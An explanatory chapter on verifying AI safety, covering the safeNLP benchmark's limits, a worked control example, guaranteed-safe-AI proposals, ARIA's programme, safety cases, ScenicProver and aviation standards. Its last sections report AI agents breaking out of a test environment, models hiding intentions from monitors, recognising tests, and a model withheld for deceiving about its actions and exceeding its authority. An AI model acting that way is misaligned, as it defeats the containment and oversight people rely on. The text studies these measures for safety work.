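The safeNLP benchmark applies neural network verification to language. One of its two networks recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer them honestly. The other recognises medical questions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, explain the method behind it:

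1. Take a sentence from the class, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants of it by introducing typing errors, changing words, and asking a language model to rephrase it.
3. Convert each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of 30 numbers, with a language model called Sentence-BERT. Sentences with similar meanings should receive similar numbers.
4. For each of the 30 positions in the list, find the smallest and largest values among the variants. These 30 intervals form a box.
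5. Prove that the network gives the same answer, "yes, this belongs to the class", at every point in the box.

The proof covers the network, which has 128 hidden units and about 4,000 parameters, but not Sentence-BERT, which has 22 million. It therefore doesn't guarantee where the embedding of a new sentence will fall.

Most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence. In two dimensions, a box around variants at (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), which may be unlike anything a person would write. In 30 dimensions a box has about a billion corners, and seven variants can occupy at most seven of them. The extra points do no harm if the proof succeeds, but they can make it fail, because the verifier may find one where the network outputs "no". Embeddings can't be converted back into sentences, so developers can't easily find out whether the counterexample matters. Even a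 complete verifier can raise what amounts to a false alarm, because the specification is itself an over-approximation.

The opposite problem is that a user's sentence may fall outside every box. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating new variants of the same sentences and counting how many fell inside at least one box. The table shows the results for ordinary training. The proofs come from ERAN, a verifier based on abstract interpretation.

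| Shape of the boxes | Chatbot questions: boxes proved | Chatbot questions: new variants inside | Medical questions: boxes proved | Medical questions: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cube around each sentence (± 0.005) | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Larger cube around each sentence (± 0.05) | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around the variants of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
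| One large box for the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

The tiny cubes have the highest proved share, but for medical questions they contained only 10 of 11,209 new variants. Boxes around variants are a better compromise, particularly with a stronger verifier and training that targets the boxes. Together, these raised the proved share to about 45% for chatbot questions and 88% for medical ones.

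These figures probably overstate the protection for real users. The count of new variants includes those in boxes that the verifier failed to prove, and the new variants came from much the same kinds of edit as the boxes. If a user phrases the question completely differently, it may fall outside every box.

### Wrong sentences in a proved box

A box can also contain sentences that belong to another class. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased sentence is no longer a question about whether the chatbot is human. If the embedding of the rephrased sentence is in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it.

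For chatbot questions, this error is mostly an inconvenience, because the chatbot would say it is a machine when nobody had asked. The same error would be serious in a filter that verifies boxes of harmless requests, because a dangerous request inside a box would be certain to get through.

Two people checked a sample of the variants. One judged that 20% of the chatbot questions rephrased by a language model had the wrong label, and the other judged that 24% did. They often disagreed about which sentences were wrong, so these rates are rough, but they are far too high to assume that rephrasing preserves meaning.

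Another gap is that the specification requires the answer "yes" inside the boxes but never requires "no" anywhere, so a network that answers "yes" to every sentence satisfies all 1,080 properties in the benchmark. Training on the boxes can push a network in this direction. With Sentence-BERT, it raised the share of chatbot questions that the network caught from 91% to 99%, but the share of the network's "yes" answers that were correct fell from 96% to 85%. With a larger embedding model, the share of correct "yes" answers fell from 97% to 60%. The number of proved boxes is therefore meaningful only alongside the network's ordinary error rates.

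### An unmodelled push

The running example shows what happens when the specification is right and the model is wrong. Suppose the floor slopes slightly, which nobody included in the model, and this adds 0.1 to x at every step:

x_next = 1.5x − u + 0.1.

In the old model, the fallback controller, which always applies its strongest correction, u = 0.8, can hold any x up to 1.6. With the push, x rises from 1.6 to 1.7, 1.85 and then 2.075, exceeding the system's limit of 2 in three steps.

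The fallback can hold x only if 1.5x − 0.7 is at most x, so the true recoverable limit is 1.4. In general, a push of up to w lowers the limit to 1.6 − 2w. The monitor's prediction also leaves out the push, so the monitor has to switch when the predicted state exceeds 1.3.

The table shows how the same push affects earlier results for the running example.

| Method | Result in the old model | With a push of 0.1 |
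|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation (g = 0.6) | x stays between 0 and 1 | Still true, but x approaches 1 instead of 0 |
| Bounded checking (g = 0.4) | No violation within 7 steps | False: from 1, x exceeds 2 at step 5 |
| Monitor with fallback, limit 1.6 | x never exceeds 1.6 | False: from 1.6, x exceeds 2 at step 3 |
| Restriction of u to at least 0.5x (g = 0.4) | x never increases | False: from 1, x exceeds 2 at step 11 |
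| Monitor that only reports x > 2 | Every report is correct | Still true |

The first proof survives by luck, because at x = 1 the controller happens to pull the state back by exactly 0.1.

A push of 0.1 in the other direction reveals a mistake in the specification. From a start at 0, the controller with g = 0.6 takes x to −0.1, −0.31, −0.751, −1.677 and −3.622. The safety proof is still correct because x never exceeds 2, but the machine ends up nearly twice as far from its proper position as the specification allows in the positive direction.

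Of the four methods, runtime monitoring depends least on a model if the monitor only has to detect violations. It compares a measurement with a limit without predicting anything, though it still needs a working sensor and the right limit. A monitor that must also prevent violations needs a model of what the fallback can achieve. Isolation needs little modelling too, but it works only if the harm has to pass through something the developer can cut off.

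Engineers can make a model safer by allowing for errors in it. For instance, they can prove safety for every push up to some limit W, which is over-approximation applied to the world. This shrinks the recoverable set, to x ≤ 1 for W = 0.3 and to x ≤ 0 for W = 0.8. Past measurements also can't prove that every future push will be within W.

A monitor can help by comparing each new state with the model's prediction. From x = 1.1 with g = 0.4, the old model predicts 1.21, but the sensor reads 1.31. The difference reveals the push while x is still below 1.4, where the fallback can hold it. If x started at 1.6, the warning would come too late for the fallback to hold it.

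### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers think that this approach can be extended to very capable AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose that developers combine three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable;
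- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification in the world model.

The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the risk of a specified harm is below one in a million. The proposal grades each component from weak to strong, so it includes versions much weaker than a full proof.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro make the stronger claim that such systems are "the only path to controllable AGI". They argue that even a superintelligence can't do what mathematics or physics makes impossible. Proofs of safety may be too hard for people to find, but an AI could write them and a small, trusted program could check them.

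Critics accept that AI can help find proofs, but they object that proofs apply to symbols and that most of the work lies in building an accurate model of the world. NASA's engineers used formal tools to check the Perseverance rover's software for bugs before it landed on Mars, but nobody proved that the rover would land safely. Despite enormous investment, self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they won't crash.

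Biology is even harder to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless would apparently require predicting its effect on a human body. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple bacterial cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion much more complicated cells. Modelling a body also requires data about its starting state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes. Critics doubt that human-level AI would close these gaps soon, since many human experts have already worked on them for decades.

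Supporters reply that this criticism applies to a much broader guarantee than the one they propose. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. This requires comparing the requested sequence with a list, which doesn't take a model of the human body. Similarly, engineers can bound a car's stopping distance without simulating the atoms in its brakes, if they assume a minimum amount of friction.

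This reply works, but it narrows the guarantee, because the synthesiser would still make a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. As with the sentences in safeNLP, a list of known examples doesn't define the whole category. In 2025 Wittmann and colleagues used AI tools to redesign known toxins, and screening software missed many of the new versions until its developers updated it. The study was computational, so it didn't establish that the redesigned toxins would work.

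It is hard to see what the narrower guarantee would be for harm that depends on how people react, such as misinformation. A true statement can inform one reader and mislead another, and a chatbot's developer has no usable model of how either reader will react.

Suppose a proof limits the risk of harm to δ if the world model is right, and the probability that the model is wrong is η. The total risk is then at most δ + η. If δ is one in a billion and η is 1%, the proof supports a limit of only about 1%, and reducing δ further hardly changes it. AI-written proofs reduce δ, while η depends on measurement, testing and knowledge of the domain. The critics are therefore right where η is large, as it is for most questions about human bodies and societies. Their argument is much weaker for software, where the model can be nearly exact.

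### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the proposal so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in 2024 under Dalrymple. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems to use its tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. This supports the premise that AI can help write proofs, although it is a forecast by one of the proposal's main advocates.

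Nora Ammann now directs the programme, which is due to end in 2027. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she reports that the £18 million set aside for training went to the tools instead, and that countries have become less likely to agree soon on requiring formal checks before powerful AI can act. For these reasons, the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. The change doesn't refute the original proposal, because neither reason was a failure to model the physical world. But it puts software first, where the critics' objections are weakest.

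By 2026 the programme had funded work on modelling languages, proof databases and ways for people to inspect specifications. Ammann still presents guarantees for applications such as balancing a power grid as something that success would make possible. She agrees with the critics that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine carefully. She also agrees that users need good reason to believe that a proof describes the system they actually have, and that somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable, though the people affected may disagree. To catch errors in the world model, she proposes monitors that check whether new observations are consistent with it.

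Ammann and Dalrymple both cite HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, as evidence that verified software can resist attack. In one test, professional hackers were given full control of one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer, but they couldn't break into the parts that controlled its flight. The proofs behind this result covered the software, including the separation between its parts, but did not establish that the helicopter would stay in the air.

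Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems, such as those in power grids and air traffic control. A firewall receives and sends packets of data, so its specification can be as exact as the rules for ACAS Xu. An attacker with a stolen password could still get through, because the attacker's packets would satisfy every rule.

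## Combining the methods in one safety case

A verified firewall protects only one part of a power grid. To judge whether the whole grid is safe enough, engineers have to combine the proof about the firewall with test results, records of past faults and assumptions about the staff. They usually do this in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable before the argument can succeed.

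A safety case begins with one claim about the whole system and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. In the running example, the main claim might be that x never exceeds 2 on a particular factory floor. It could follow from three smaller claims: the sensor reads x accurately, the corrections are strong enough, and the floor is nearly level. The evidence could be calibration records for the sensor, a proof for the corrections, and a survey for the floor.

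### Assume-guarantee contracts

Engineers can check that such claims fit together by writing them as *assume-guarantee contracts*. A contract consists of an assumption A and a guarantee G, and a component satisfies it if G holds whenever A does. In the running example with a monitor and a fallback controller, the contracts might be:

- Sensor: if the temperature is between 0 and 40 °C, the reading is within 0.05 of x.
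- Equipment: if the supply voltage is normal, it can apply a correction of 0.8.
- Monitor: if the reading is within 0.05 of x and the equipment can apply a correction of 0.8, x stays at or below 1.6.

The monitor assumes exactly what the sensor and the equipment guarantee, so chaining the three contracts shows that x stays at or below 1.6 if the temperature and voltage are in range. If developers replace the sensor, they only need to check the new one against the sensor's contract.

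Contracts can also depend on each other. If the sensor is accurate only while x is at most 1.6, it relies on the monitor to keep x within that limit, and the monitor relies on the sensor's readings to do so. This isn't circular, because each reading depends on the current state, which depends on the reading one step earlier. If x starts in range, the argument works step by step, like a proof by induction.

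At 50 °C, any sensor reading satisfies the contract, because the contract guarantees nothing at that temperature. Zheng and colleagues stress that contracts for learned components are not formal guarantees by themselves. Someone still has to show that each component satisfies its contract and that the assumptions about the surroundings are true.

### Emergency braking in ScenicProver

*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines contracts with proofs, simulations and assumptions. The tool calculates a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification.

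The main case study is a simulated car with automatic emergency braking, which must stay more than 5 metres behind the car in front. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance, and the system uses the median of the three. The radar has a guarantee if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, the laser has one if there is no rain or snow, and the camera has none.

When both conditions hold, the radar and laser are each within 0.1 metres of the true distance, so the median is too, whatever the camera reading is. For instance, if the true distance is 20 metres and the readings are 20.1, 19.95 and 3, the median is 19.95. This argument covers about 35% of the simulated situations, so all the testing time can go to the other 65%.

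The table lists the main claims in the safety case and the support for each.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The radar is accurate if the car in front is wide enough | Asserted |
| The laser is accurate without rain or snow | Asserted |
| The speedometer is exact | Asserted |
| Full braking slows the car by a stated amount per step | Asserted, with probability 99% |
| The distance estimate is accurate when both sensor guarantees apply | Proved from the claims about the sensors |
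| The distance estimate is accurate in other conditions | Simulated, at least 93.34% of runs |
| The controller brakes fully when the estimate is too short | Proved |
| Together, these claims keep the car far enough away | Proved |

After 8 hours of simulation, the tool calculated that the distance estimate is accurate in at least 95.59% of all runs. It then added the possible failure rates, 4.41% for the estimate and 1% for the brakes, which leaves 94.59% for the whole car. Adding them is safe even if the failures are related, because any overlap makes the combined failure rate smaller. Without the sensor guarantees, the tool had to test the estimate in all conditions and reached only 91.55% in the same time. With them, it passed 91.55% within 15 minutes.

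Both results have a confidence of 99.8%, meaning that if somebody repeated the whole procedure many times, at least 99.8% of the bounds would be correct. The tool gets this figure by multiplying the 99.9% confidence of the simulations by the 99.9% confidence of the braking claim, which assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent.

A bound of 94.59% still allows a failure in about one run in 18. The true failure rate may be lower, because the simulations count every error of more than 0.1 metres as a failure, even if the car brakes in time. But the bound also depends on the asserted figures, and would fall to 90.59% if the brakes worked with a probability of only 95%. The argument also assumes that neither car exceeds 5.4 metres per second, or about 19 kilometres per hour.

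The case study's camera adds a small random error to the true distance instead of using a real neural network. The study therefore shows how to build an argument around a learned component, but it doesn't measure how well one would perform. Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work.

Undecidability affects the last claim in the table, because its proof uses nonlinear arithmetic with rounding, and no algorithm can decide every statement of that kind. ScenicProver therefore lets a user supply the proof, which the proof assistant Lean 4 checks. The team wrote the car's proofs by hand, which took significant time. In a second case study of similar complexity, the AI coding agent Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks these proofs too, and ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved, so the agent can't substitute easier ones.

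### How much testing a partial proof saves

In the second case study, a simulated drone flies along a wall in the wind. A proof covers the 53% of situations where satellite reception is good and the wind is weak enough. It again relies on asserted limits for the sensors and the drone's response to commands. After 8 hours, the combined method gave a bound of 99.81%, compared with 99.61% for testing alone.

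Neither method found a failure, so the difference comes entirely from the number of situations each one covered. Testing alone covered 1,752 situations, while the combined method covered 3,718 by simulating only 1,738 and using the proof for the rest.

If n randomly chosen situations contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 6.9/n with 99.9% confidence. A bound of one in a million therefore requires about 6.9 million situations, which would take about 20 months at the combined method's speed. A proof reduces this testing only in proportion to the share of situations it covers, so covering half of them halves the testing, and a 99% reduction would require covering 99% of them.

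### Covering each other's gaps

All four methods can contribute to one safety case for the running example with g = 0.6. With a push of w from the sloping floor, the next state is 0.9x + w for any x from 0 to 1. The case could work as follows:

1. *Over-approximation* proves that the network keeps x between 0 and 1 for every push from 0 to 0.1.
2. A *monitor* switches to the fallback controller, which applies a correction of 0.8, whenever x exceeds 1. This can happen only if an assumption of the proof is false.
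3. A *restriction* allows the machine to run only on floors where the push is between 0 and 0.22. The network can then take x no higher than 1.12 before the monitor switches.
4. *Bounded checking* shows that the fallback brings x back below 1 within four steps. In the worst case, x goes from 1.12 to 1.10, 1.07, 1.025 and 0.9575.

The network then takes over again, so x never exceeds 1.12. The bounded check is enough because the recovery always ends where either the first proof applies or the monitor can switch again.

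Each part is necessary. Without the monitor, a push of 0.22 would take x from 1 past 2 at the 18th step. Without the restriction, a push of 0.3 would take x from 1 to 1.2, where the fallback is too weak, and x would pass 2 four steps later. Without the proof about the network, a single missing correction could take x from 1 to 1.72, where the fallback is also too weak.

However, the network, the monitor and the fallback's timing all depend on the same sensor. If the sensor sticks at 0.5 while x is 1, the network applies a correction of only 0.3 and the monitor doesn't switch. Even on a level floor, x then passes 2 at the fourth step.

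### When the component and the monitor fail together

Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses 1% of dangerous failures. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in 100,000 hours. This is correct only if the 1% miss rate holds in the situations where the component fails. A monitor might miss 1% of failures in ordinary tests but nearly all failures in fog, which could also be where the component usually fails.

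Let s be the share of the component's failures that come from a condition that also defeats the monitor. If the monitor misses 1% of the others, the number of undetected failures per hour is

(s + 0.01(1 − s)) / 1,000.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | Undetected failures |
|---|---|
| 0% | One in 100,000 hours |
| 1% | One in about 50,000 hours |
| 10% | One in about 9,200 hours |
| 90% | One in about 1,100 hours |

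A shared cause behind 10% of failures makes the result eleven times worse. Improving the monitor so that it missed only 0.1% of the other failures would hardly help, because the rate would still be about one in 9,900 hours. A different type of sensor could help much more, if it works in conditions where the old one fails.

The miss rate is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most 1% of real failures, a developer would need to observe about 300 failures without a miss. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours. But running the complete system for 300,000 hours without an undetected failure would directly show a rate of undetected failures below one in 100,000 hours, so multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate saves no testing. Developers can collect failures faster by introducing faults on purpose, but those may be easier to detect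 than real ones.

In the braking example, ScenicProver adds failure probabilities instead of multiplying them, so it doesn't have to assume that failures are independent. Adding is the right method when every component has to work. When a monitor is meant to catch a component's failures, the chance that both fail is at most the smaller of their two failure probabilities, and no tighter bound is possible without knowing how the failures are related. A safety case that claims a lower probability needs evidence that the failures have separate causes.

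### What standards accept as evidence

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules for AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

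Developers can use EASA's concept paper for guidance on justifying the use of AI. The 2024 edition lists formal methods, which include over-approximation and bounded checking, as a possible way to verify a trained model. It also calls for defining an operating domain and monitoring whether inputs stay within it, so it draws on all four methods. AVweb reports that the June 2026 edition extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI system for detecting other aircraft. EASA's AI programme manager thought the system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

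A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, is writing a process for developing and certifying machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324. It was still a draft in 2025. The drafts use restriction in two ways, by concentrating on models that don't keep learning in service and by requiring a defined operating domain. Much of the remaining evidence comes from data requirements and testing.

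ASTM F3269 relies on a single method, runtime monitoring with a fallback. ASTM International first published it for drones in 2017 and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. It applies to any function too complex to verify in the usual way, including a learned one. The safety argument depends on the monitor and fallback, so a shared cause of failure would be especially damaging.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Manufacturers who follow it write a structured safety argument for each AI system, supported by evidence about its data, design and testing. The specification includes restriction, in the form of defined input conditions, and monitoring after release.

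### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI wants to use safety cases before a model is finished. In September 2026, its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model (one of the most capable) may continue. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

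According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and ask for three kinds of safeguard:

- *Alignment training:* developers check the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and track whether the model recognises when somebody is testing it.
- *Containment:* they isolate the model and have other models try to break out, so that they can close the gaps.
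- *Monitoring:* they watch for harmful actions during training, alert a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

Containment is a restriction, and monitoring with an automatic pause is a runtime monitor with a fallback. Another rule bars the automated graders that reward the model from seeing its chain of thought. This addresses a possible shared cause of failure, because training could otherwise teach the model to hide bad intentions from the monitors that read it.

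卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI plans to review these cases. Somebody from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

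OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and was training frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the isolated environment. In the Hugging Face incident in July, the company's agents broke out of a test environment. This showed that isolation alone isn't enough, so the company now combines several layers of protection.

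This evidence differs in kind from a proof, because a failed escape attempt shows only that one attempt didn't work. Proofs could still support parts of the case. Methods like those used in HACMS might verify some of the barriers around a model, but they wouldn't show what the model would do if it got out.

Using several layers multiplies safety only if they fail for different reasons. For example, a model that is good at finding security flaws may be more likely both to escape from its environment and to disable the monitor. If the model can also tell when it is being tested, the monitor's success rate in tests may not apply elsewhere.

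In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that even full compliance with the guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, though he considers them a large improvement. He would also count any attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. This would give developers more data about how often the model fails.

Tests can justify withholding a model more easily than releasing one. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes exceeded its authority. Those failures were reason enough to withhold the model, but passing the same tests would not have been enough to justify its release.
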